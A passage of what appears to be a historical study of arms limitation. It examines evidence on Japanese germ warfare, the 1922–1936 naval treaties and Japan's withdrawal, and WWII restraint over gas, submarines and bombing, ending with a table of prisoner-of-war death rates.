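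The Soviet Union did try members of Unit 731, at Khabarovsk in 1949. Russia has since given China records of Soviet interrogations, and China released some in December 2025. *Archives throw light on Japan's dark history* (Meng, 2025) reports that the prisoners in these records admitted preparing and carrying out germ warfare. Their captors wanted confessions, just as the American interrogators in Tokyo had a use for denials, so the Soviet records are persuasive only where other documents confirm them.

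Several recent finds provide such documents, though they cover less than some headlines suggest. In 2025 Japan's National Archives released the rosters of the germ warfare units in Nanjing and Guangzhou, as The Japan Times reported. The rosters confirm who served in the units but not what they did. In 2026 Matsuno published a 1941 production report from the Sone plant, which filled gas shells. Xinhua's *Newly unearthed wartime records expose inner workings of Japan's poison gas bomb factory* (2026) says the report records injuries to workers and rising output. The report is official and dates from the war, which makes it stronger evidence than testimony given decades later.

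*Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Evans, 1997) cites a Chinese estimate that Japan left behind more than two million chemical shells. In an interview released in August 2026, a former Unit 731 medic described the burial of gas shells during the 1945 retreat (Xinhua, *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China*, 2026). Chinese researchers have identified a unit of about 70 men whose job was to move and bury such shells, and they hope its records will help locate the remaining sites.

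## Tonnage figures and diplomatic records: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Unlike the rules on gas, the naval treaties came under strain in peacetime, so most of the evidence on them dates from before the Second World War. Tonnage figures show what the navies built. The conference papers, especially Japan's, show why governments accepted the limits and why Japan left the treaties.

### The bargain of 1922

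After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan's plan, the "eight-eight fleet", called for eight of each. Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. The navy was the largest item in both the Japanese and American postwar budgets, and Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, counts this spending among the main reasons for the talks.

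Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. He offered to give up 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, and asked Britain to give up 23 and Japan 25. After three months of bargaining, the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), then set these ceilings for the future:

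| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The last two figures in the capital ship ratio, which historians usually write as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, should be 1.67. The 1.75 fits the rounded totals of 500,000 and 175,000 tons that Costlow and others give.

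The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. The parties abandoned their building programmes and agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, including two ships for Britain and some replacements for France and Italy. They had to sink each discarded ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to remove the guns and ammunition from the first group of discarded ships. Governments promised to tell one another the displacement and dimensions of every replacement. But the treaty provided no inspectors, so verification depended on honest declarations and on whatever each navy could find out.

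In the last part of the bargain, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build or improve fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and the Kuriles for Japan, but not Hawaii or Singapore.

### What 60 and 70 per cent meant to Japanese planners

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and its navy had treated that figure as essential since 1907. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, explains why in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japanese planners expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight one great battle near Japan, and they assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. According to their intelligence reports, American planners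 also wanted a three-to-two superiority.

Against a Japanese fleet of 70, an American fleet of 100 has a superiority of 100 ÷ 70, or 1.43, which is too little. Against a fleet of 60 it has 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, which is enough. The dividing line is a Japanese fleet two-thirds the size of the American one. On this reasoning, Japan would be defeated at 60 per cent but have a good chance of victory at 70. The calculation treated all ships as equal and assumed that the Americans would send their whole fleet, but war games had made the 70 per cent figure what Asada calls an obsession.

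The freeze on bases made the 60 per cent ratio easier for Japan to accept. If an American fleet lost a tenth of its strength on a long voyage without bases, it would arrive with 90 against Japan's 60, the 1.5 to 1 advantage it was thought to need. Any greater loss would favour Japan.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted this trade. He had invented the eight-eight plan but told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States. At the start of the talks, Japan's capital ship fleet was 55 per cent the size of America's and its national output 18 per cent, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Naval officials in Tokyo told him that the 70 per cent ratio was "absolutely mandatory", but that the conference also had to succeed, because failure would start an arms race that Japan was bound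 to lose. American code-breakers were reading the Japanese telegrams, and according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the messages confirmed press reports of what Japan would accept.

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, no relation to the minister, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He argued that a rich country could build a fleet quickly once war began, so a poor one needed more ships in peacetime. He also thought that a sovereign country had a right to equality, so even 70 per cent was a concession. When Japan accepted 60, he wept and shouted, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." His superior overruled him, but the navy remained divided over how a weaker country should prepare.

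### Cruisers, and the failure at Geneva

The ban on new capital ships held. After Britain began its two permitted ships in 1922, the three largest navies started no others until 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended, when Britain began two more. The holiday did stop new battleships, although Arms Control Wonk calls the ten-year holiday a fiction because competition moved to other types of ship.

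The treaty limited other surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill's judgement that the conference ensured a large increase in the size and armament of cruisers.

The Japanese navy planned to use these ships to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific and so make up for the unfavourable ratio. Large submarines and heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns) would do much of this work. Asada describes how Katō Kanji, who commanded Japan's combined fleet from December 1926, also drilled his crews relentlessly at night. On a moonless night in August 1927, four cruisers collided, causing 120 casualties. Katō told his commanders that the navy must devote itself even more to such drills.

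President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the Washington ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed away from the main negotiations. The conference broke down mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Britain wanted about 70 of them to protect its scattered trade routes and preferred smaller ships. The Americans had fewer overseas bases and wanted larger ships that could sail farther. Equal total tonnage would therefore not have settled how many cruisers the two countries could build or how powerful each ship should be.

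On 16 July the Japanese and British delegates sketched a compromise that gave Japan 65 per cent of the British or American tonnage in cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The Japanese calculated that this came to 68.7 per cent overall, only 1.3 points short of the 70 per cent in their instructions. Ōsumi Mineo, the vice-minister of the navy in Tokyo and an ally of Katō Kanji, ordered the delegates to withdraw it. The talks then broke down over a disagreement between the British and Americans before anyone had to settle the Japanese ratio.

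The details were hard to settle even though the governments were on good terms. The U.S. Naval Institute's account also attributes the conference's failure to leaders who had not staked their reputations on its success. Coolidge sent a second-level delegation, and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, paid the conference little attention.

### London, 1930

The stock-market crash of October 1929 gave governments a new reason to save money. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald led the British delegation at the London conference, which opened in January 1930, and the US president, Herbert Hoover, sent his secretaries of state and the navy. The first article of the treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936. Limiting smaller warships was more difficult.

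Japan's navy made three demands. The American senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, worked out a compromise in private talks.

| Type of ship | What the Japanese navy demanded | What the compromise gave it |
|---|---|---|
| All smaller warships together | 70% of American tonnage | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% | About 60%, though slightly above 70% until 1936 |
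| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

The United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, so Japan would have 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935. Japan's share would then fall as the remaining American ships entered service.

Wakatsuki Reijirō, the civilian head of Japan's delegation, thought he had obtained nearly everything. His naval advisers thought he had won the least important demand and lost the other two. Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the offer to a pie crust without filling. He told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that it would upset Japan's war plans. The submarine limit would make it harder to capture the Philippines and wear down the American fleet.

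Hamaguchi accepted the treaty anyway, after Emperor Hirohito told him to make every effort to conclude it in the interest of world peace. When news of the decision reached London, angry young officers gave one of the civilian delegates a bloody nose. The delegation signed on 22 April 1930.

### The revolt in the Japanese navy

The opponents of naval limits had been gaining ground since 1922. Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister that year and wanted civilians to run the navy ministry, but he died in August 1923 before he could make the change. By then the general staffs had written a new national defence policy, in which they described war with the United States as inevitable sooner or later, and Katō had reluctantly agreed to it while seriously ill. The treaty had also damaged the careers of ordinary officers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the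 one before.

The Japanese navy split between a group that accepted the treaties, mostly in the ministry, and a "fleet faction" around Katō Kanji in the general staff and among sea-going officers. The argument over the London treaty became a constitutional dispute about whether the cabinet could set the size of the navy against the general staff's advice. In November 1930 a right-wing extremist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. In May 1932 young naval officers, three of them from the academy classes affected by the cuts, took part in the murder of Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi.

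Japan's departure therefore followed years of naval opposition to the treaties. In July 1930, three months after the London treaty, Japan's Supreme Military Council formally told the emperor that the navy opposed extending it beyond 1936. After becoming navy minister in 1933, Ōsumi pushed the treaties' leading supporters into early retirement. From mid-1933 the ministry stepped up a public relations campaign, which the study *Return to great power competition* traces. In 1934 the navy asked for a "common upper limit", meaning the same ceiling for Japan as for Britain and the United States.

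Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. A conference met in London a year later, but the British and Americans refused Japan naval equality, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The American press reacted calmly, and the Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!"

Political scientists disagree about who was to blame for Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy acted rationally as an institution, because its job was to oppose limits that it thought endangered the country. He blames a political system that let the navy's opinion become the government's. The Japanese records partly support this. But in 1921 and 1930, under the same institutions, civilian leaders and moderate admirals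 overruled the general staff. The difference by 1934 was that the moderates had gone and politicians had reason to fear for their lives.

### Declared and actual tonnages

Each government reported the size of its own ships, and several reported false figures. Historians know the true tonnages mainly from builders' records that became available after the war.

| Ship or class | Country | Declared tons | Approximate actual tons | Excess |
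|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō-class heavy cruisers | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| Zara-class heavy cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| *Littorio*, battleship | Italy | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |
| *Bismarck*, battleship | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Admiral Hipper-class heavy cruisers | Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |

An excess does not always prove an intention to cheat. Designers of the period often underestimated a ship's final weight, and this caused part of the Japanese excess. The German excesses are too large to be accidents. Even a government that found its new cruiser 10 percent overweight by accident could have admitted it, and these governments did not. The extra weight mattered in battle because designers could use it for armour, engines or fuel.

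Other navies knew some of this. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to go to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British experts there concluded that she was well over the limit. Britain did not use this as a reason to leave the treaty. But British intelligence largely accepted the declared 35,000 tons for the *Bismarck* until after the war had begun, partly because a ship's weight is hard to judge from outside without accurate plans.

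Yet none of the parties secretly built an extra battleship. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés can watch, and everyone could count the finished ships, so the rule on numbers held better than the rule on weight. This fits Schelling's point that enemies find it easier to keep a limit when both can see whether the other has crossed it. It also means the total tonnage figures in diplomatic papers are a better guide to how many ships each country had than to how strong those ships were.

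Japan's largest deception broke no treaty, because the limits no longer bound it when it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. Early in 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The three powers responded in June by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons. That was still far below the real size of the *Yamato*, and American intelligence did not learn the calibre of its guns until late in the war.

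### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

Germany was outside the Washington system because the Treaty of Versailles already limited its navy to a few small battleships and forbade it submarines. Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935. In June, without French consent, Britain agreed that the German surface fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the British one. Germany could have 45 per cent of Britain's submarine strength and could claim equality if it judged this necessary. A second agreement in 1937 bound Germany to the limits then in force on the size of individual ships.

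British officials hoped to fix the size of the German fleet before it became dangerous. The agreement replaced a limit that Germany was already ignoring with one it had accepted. But the new limit hardly restrained Germany, because its yards could not have built a surface fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's by 1939. By the test used for gas, staying under that limit does not count as keeping the agreement.

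Hitler abandoned the agreement as soon as it limited the fleet he wanted. In December 1938 Germany claimed equality in submarines, and in January 1939 Hitler approved a plan for a fleet that would have broken the 35 per cent limit. He denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain guaranteed Poland's independence and four months before the war began.

### How the treaties ended

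One of the Washington treaty's two exit provisions allowed any party to end the treaty for everyone by giving at least two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan followed this procedure, so its exit was legal and its rivals had two years to prepare for it.

A country at war could also suspend its obligations until the war ended if it thought its naval defence required this, after notifying the others. It still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships or take over warships that its yards were building for another country. The remaining parties would then consult, and if they could not agree on changes, any of them could suspend the treaty too. After the war, all the parties would meet to revise the treaty.

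No country used this clause, because the Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936, before any of the naval wars it was meant for. The tonnage limits of 1930 ended on the same day, although that treaty's submarine rules continued. Britain, France and the United States replaced the limits with the weaker treaty of March 1936, which limited the size and guns of each ship and required countries to announce building plans in advance, but did not limit total tonnage.

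The 1936 treaty also had a war clause, which let a country at war suspend any or all of its obligations. Britain could therefore have kept some of the limits, such as the one on battleship size, which also bound the neutral United States. But in August and September 1939, as war with Germany began, the British government decided to drop them all. It had little to gain by keeping them, because Germany had already abandoned the limit on its total tonnage and Britain needed the freedom to build whatever its shipyards could produce.

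The naval treaties are therefore poor evidence on whether a limit on possession can survive a great war, since their drafters did not expect it to, but better evidence on whether it can survive the approach of one.

### Did the treaties help or harm?

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians today generally agree that the treaties improved relations and cut spending for a time. Costlow objects that the governments had already decided to spend less. In 1919 Britain told its armed services to plan on the assumption of no great war for ten years, the US Congress wanted to balance its budget, and Katō Tomosaburō knew that Japan could not afford its naval programme. All this is true, but it does not show that the treaty was unnecessary. Each government found it easier to stop when the others promised to stop too, and without the treaty Japan would probably have finished some ships it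 already had under construction.

The United States was not building even the ships the treaties allowed, which weakens the harsher judgement that the treaties left it and Britain too weak to deter Japan. Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that the two countries "did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s" because of the system established at Washington. But in 1936, Arms Control Wonk notes, the United States did not plan to reach full treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress and the president, "supported by the public", for the lack of ships. Congress also refused money to improve the harbour at Guam in 1939, more than two years after the freeze on bases had ended.

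Costlow's partial answer is that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish, so the treaties may have discouraged even the building they allowed. This probably happened in the 1920s and early 1930s. But in 1934 Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships to bring the fleet up to treaty strength, so the limits also gave supporters of a larger navy a target.

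Some historians blame the design of the treaties. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system was vulnerable because it left out some important countries and some kinds of weapons. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, argues that Hughes had joined arms limits to a political settlement in Asia, but that later negotiators neglected the settlement while they haggled over ratios. Both criticisms are fair, but a broader treaty would still have needed Japan's consent.

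The best explanation for the collapse is the change in who controlled Japanese policy. The repeated game can show how the two Katōs differed. With the earlier scores of 5 for building alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race, restraint needs at least an even chance of another round. Katō Tomosaburō, who expected a race to ruin Japan, would have scored the race even lower. Katō Kanji saw an inferior ratio as a defeat. If he scored restraint under that ratio at 1, the same as a race, the required chance would be (5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 100 percent, and an American threat to outbuild Japan could not hold him to the treaty.

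In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and leave Japan to surrender without a fight. Costlow sees this as a window of opportunity that the treaties created and slow rearmament prolonged. But the treaty limits had expired almost five years earlier. The Japanese planners were alarmed by the arms race that Katō Tomosaburō had expected Japan to lose, and they chose to attack before they lost it.

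## Comparisons within one war: submarine rules and limits on bombing

Britain and Germany entered the war in 1939 having promised not to use poison gas first, not to let their submarines sink merchant ships without warning, and not to bomb civilians. Both kept the first promise throughout the war. Germany broke the second within weeks, and both had broken the third within a year.

The enemies, the stakes and most of the leaders were the same in all three cases, so a cause that applied equally to all of them cannot explain why only one limit lasted. Hitler's ruthlessness therefore cannot explain the difference. Neither can the mere existence of a treaty, because both countries were parties to the submarine rules as well as the Geneva Protocol. But with only three practices to compare, more than one explanation may fit.

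### The submarine rules and the *Athenia*

The rules of 1930, which the London protocol of 1936 repeated, held submarines to the same law as surface warships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and with land or another ship close by.

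A cruiser could follow these rules without much trouble, but a submarine had to surface to do so, which exposed it to guns and aircraft. It also had no room for a liner's passengers.

At first Hitler wanted his navy to obey the submarine rules. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and America. When Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, 18 of Germany's 26 ocean-going submarines were already in position around the British Isles. Their captains had orders to observe the rules, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine force, repeated the orders by radio that day.

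That evening Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of the submarine *U-30*, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* about 250 miles north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler and Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, were sure that no German submarine had done it. Dönitz suspected one of his captains, but the navy learned what had happened only when Lemp returned at the end of the month.

Lemp said he had taken the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both details. The evening was clear, and the submarine came within about 800 yards, close enough to see that the liner had lifeboats and no guns. Legro blames the submarine force's training. Dönitz had taught his captains to be aggressive and miss no opportunity, in the tradition of the First World War campaign against trade. On the eve of war, the navy had to explain how to stop and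 search ships because the captains' training had not covered it.

A naval staff paper of 22 September makes Lemp's excuse harder to trust. It suggested that the navy's leaders give "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used, if captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the victims for warships. Lemp made this claim when he came home about a week later. Dönitz testified after the war that a staff officer had written the paper and that the navy never issued such an order. Lemp may still have made an honest mistake, since he was a young captain on the first night of the war with Britain.

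The Royal Navy trained its submarine crews differently, to gather intelligence and attack warships rather than merchant ships. It regarded the battleship as the "final arbiter" of war at sea and the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. On 10 September, HMS *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*, by mistake. The *Oxley* was the first ship sunk by a British submarine in the war.

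On 12 December HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The captain could have fired from under water, but he surfaced and ordered the liner to stop. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. According to Legro, the *Bremen* was carrying troops, which would have made it a lawful target. The captain wrote in his patrol report that he thought international law bound him and that the navy had specifically stressed this at the start of the war.

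Both navies had therefore given much the same order, but their captains behaved differently. This compares only two captains, though, and in different conditions. Lemp had been at war for a few hours, and the *Salmon*'s captain for three months.

### From restraint to unrestricted attacks

Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as a deliberate breach. It armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. These were defensive measures, but they made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and stop a ship.

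German submariners used them to argue that the rules were unworkable, and the navy lifted its restrictions one at a time. It first let captains sink ships that used their radios when ordered to stop, then darkened ships near Britain, and then enemy merchant ships in general. By October Germany was attacking British trade largely without restriction.

Those weeks fit the security dilemma quite well, because Britain's steps to protect its ships made German submarines less safe. They also fit Legro's prediction that a service will use incidents to argue for the kind of war it already favours. The rule itself made gradual escalation easier, because a captain looking through a periscope had to judge whether a ship was armed or likely to resist, and each exception was used to argue for the next.

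Britain could do little to retaliate in kind because its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas, leaving few ships for its submarines to sink. That changed in the spring of 1940, when Germany invaded Norway and had to send troops and supplies across the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Britain then let its submarines sink ships there on sight. The Royal Navy had hardly had time to change its opinion of submarines, but it now had valuable targets for them.

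### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States was also a party to the submarine rules. A few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the order "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". He sent it before seeing how Japanese submarines would treat merchant ships, so it was not retaliation in kind.

Legro notes that the American navy had neglected the submarine between the wars, despite its potential value in a war with Japan, so his theory would predict some reluctance to use it. But Japan depended on imported oil, food and ore, and its submarines concentrated on warships, so the United States had much to gain and fairly little to fear. American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. Pre-war training did make many captains too cautious at first, and the navy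 replaced a large number of them in 1942.

The order later helped Dönitz, whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg partly for his submarine campaign. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the American Pacific Fleet. Nimitz answered that American submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning from the first day, and had generally not rescued survivors when a rescue would have put the submarine at extra risk.

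The judges found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol, because Germany had sunk neutral ships without warning in zones it had declared and because he had ordered captains not to rescue survivors. But they did not count these breaches towards his ten-year sentence, citing Nimitz's answers and the British order to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak. The rules were still law, but the court was not willing to punish only the loser for breaking them when the winners had done so too.

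### Promises about bombing

No treaty limited bombing, though governments had tried to agree on one. In 1938 British officials considered giving up the naval blockade, Britain's most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air warfare. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same.

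These promises left it unclear which targets were legitimate. Most people accepted that bombers could attack those who took a direct part in the war effort, but factories stood among houses, and bombers at night often could not find a particular factory. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and historians still argue over whether these were defended cities and so legitimate targets. Germany's restraint was therefore clearest towards Britain.

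British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany on the night of 11 May 1940, and attacked it again, along with Aachen, three nights later. The first raid may have been an accident. The historian H. W. Koch has suggested that Bomber Command acted on its own authority, but the evidence is inconclusive, and the War Cabinet showed little irritation when it heard about the later raids. On 15 May the Cabinet officially approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

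Germany did not retaliate. According to a general's later account, Hitler assumed that someone had lost his head under the pressure of the fighting in France, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted on its own. Legro attributes the lack of retaliation to the culture of the German air force, the Luftwaffe, which prioritized destroying enemy aircraft and supporting the army. The Luftwaffe even required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing.

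But Germany had other reasons to ignore the raids. The Luftwaffe was busy helping to defeat France, and Hitler hoped for peace with Britain so that he could turn east. Legro accepts that this is part of the explanation, but replies that even in July 1940, when Britain had clearly refused to make peace, the Luftwaffe's orders were to defeat the RAF and then support an invasion, with terror bombing only in retaliation. An air force with no cultural preference might have given the same orders, since an invasion needed control of the air.

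### The stray bombs on London

On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London missed their targets and bombed the capital, causing light damage and killing four people. Hitler was furious that the crews had disobeyed his orders, and the Luftwaffe transferred them to the infantry, whereas Lemp had received only a mild rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*.

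Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. Hitler then promised to destroy British cities, and on 7 September the Luftwaffe began its mass attacks on London.

Churchill may have known that the raid was an accident. The claim that British intelligence had intercepted Hitler's ban on bombing London rests on one uncorroborated interview. The size of the raid is better evidence, because twelve aircraft were oddly few for a deliberate attack on the capital. In July Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin in reply to an attack on London, and had given 1 September as a planning date. There is little direct evidence for some historians' view that he wanted to provoke Germany into bombing London instead of the RAF's fighter bases, and the fighter force was in less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later.

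Legro traces Churchill's decision to the RAF. Its first long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, had taught that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1, and he retained officers who agreed with him. Churchill had doubted for years that bombing civilians could win a war, and he opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940. After he became prime minister three days later, air force officials pressed him to attack Germany. By 8 July he was calling for an "exterminating attack" by heavy bombers, "without which I do not see a way through".

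France had fallen in the meantime, and Britain had no army on the continent. That alone could explain why he changed his mind. But Britain did not have to choose targets in Germany. Legro points out that it could have used its bombers against the invasion preparations or in the battle against submarines.

The move to area bombing, which aimed at whole districts of cities, took another year and a half. In December 1940, a month after the Luftwaffe devastated Coventry, the RAF deliberately attacked the centre of Mannheim. In August 1941 a British study of bombing photographs found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The RAF responded by choosing larger targets. A February 1942 directive told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

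### Legro's seven outcomes

Legro compared four theories of accidents and unintended escalation: friction (Clausewitz's name for the confusion and bad luck of war), the security dilemma, standard organisation theory and organisational culture. In this version of Legro's results, "yes" means an accident or an unintended escalation.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Organisational culture | What happened |
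|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany and the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany and bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
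| Correct predictions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | |

Legro knew the outcomes when he worked out the predictions, so culture's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Random guessing would get all seven right only once in 128 attempts, but that figure applies only to predictions made without knowing the outcomes. Legro also judged each service's culture himself, though he drew on its pre-war plans and doctrine.

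Some of Legro's codings are debatable. The *Oxley* sinking broke no rule, since it was an accident between two warships of the same navy. Without it, culture correctly explains all six cases and each rival explanation two. Legro codes friction as "no" for the *Athenia* because the weather was clear, but Clausewitz meant much more than weather, and a nervous captain on his first night of war is a typical example. He codes the security dilemma as "no" for the submarine cases because the submarines had no pressing need to strike first, but this leaves out the exchange of measures in the following weeks. He counts Britain's attack on Berlin as unintended escalation, although his own evidence suggests that Churchill was looking for an excuse.

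The rival theories are also weak points of comparison. As Legro applies it, standard organisation theory predicts trouble in every case, so its score is the number of cases in which trouble occurred. Predicting restraint in every case would score four, more than any of the three rival theories.

### Culture or strategic value?

The table omits the strongest rival explanation, strategic calculation. Legro left it out because he was studying escalation that states did not want, but it has to be included to answer the wider question of why the limits broke.

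| | Gas | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Bombing of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in 1939 | Treaty | Treaty | Pledges only |
| Expected military value | Doubtful for both sides | High for Germany | High for Britain once France had fallen |
| Victim's ability to retaliate in kind | Strong | Weak, since Germany had little shipping to lose | Strong |
| Clarity of the line | Fairly clear | Blurred by armed merchant ships | Blurred by factories in cities |
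| First to abandon the limit | Neither | Germany | Britain |

The law cannot explain why restraint held for gas but not for submarines, and the ability to retaliate cannot explain why it held for gas but not for bombing. Culture, Schelling's argument about clear lines, and military value each fit all three cases. Submarines and bombers gave Germany and Britain a way to hurt an enemy they could not easily reach by land, while gas added little to what they already had.

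Desch (1998), in *Culture Clash*, made a similar complaint about cultural studies of security in general. He thought they could usefully supplement realist theories, which stress material power and interests, but were unlikely to replace them. One of his reasons was that scholars had chosen cases that could not show which theory was better. John Duffield replied in *Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), an exchange of letters, that such cases still help show that a cultural explanation is plausible. He also accused Desch of a double standard for wanting cultural theories to pass hard tests that he did not set for realism.

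In his 1996 article, Legro argues that wartime decisions about force are a hard test for cultural explanations, since most scholars expect material concerns to dominate them. This is less persuasive because culture and material interest mostly favored the same choices.

The Royal Navy is one exception. Until the late 1930s its main expected enemy was Japan, an island country that depended on shipping, and Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight it in the Pacific. Submarines were a cheaper way to blockade Japan, but the navy did not seriously consider them for this. Here culture seems to have overridden strategic interest, at least in planning. The origins of that culture are less clear. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 2013; first published in 1995), the book-length version of the argument, says the book leaves open where military preferences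 come from.

Wartime changes of policy support strategic value over military culture as the explanation for restraint. Culture changes slowly, but Britain dropped the submarine rules in the Skagerrak within weeks of the invasion of Norway, and the United States dropped them in an afternoon. The Luftwaffe, which supposedly disliked bombing cities, killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Culture may have influenced which side broke a limit first and how that side interpreted the first incidents, but it did not protect a limit for long once breaking it looked worthwhile.

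The threat of retaliation against German cities also discouraged Germany from using gas. Germany had faced no comparable threat when it dropped the submarine rules in the autumn of 1939.

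## Death rates: prisoners of war under the 1929 Geneva Convention

Governments could also retaliate against prisoners. The 1929 convention forbade this, but governments still feared it, so the prisoners each side held served as hostages for the treatment of its own captured soldiers.

Death rates are the clearest measure of how captors behaved, because deaths are easier to count than beatings or missed meals. But a death rate doesn't show whether men died from deliberate killing, neglect, disease or their own side's bombs. It also leaves out soldiers shot while surrendering. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, considers surrender the most dangerous moment for a prisoner.

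| Prisoners | Captor | Number taken | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | 5.7 million | 3.3 million | 58% |
| German | Soviet Union | 2.4 to 3.1 million | 360,000 to 1.1 million | 15% to 35% |
| American, Commonwealth and Dutch | Japan | 132,000 | 36,000 | 27% |
| American and British | Germany and Italy | 235,000 | 9,300 | 4% |
| German | Western Allies | More than 7 million | 64,000 | Under 1% |

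### Where the counts come from

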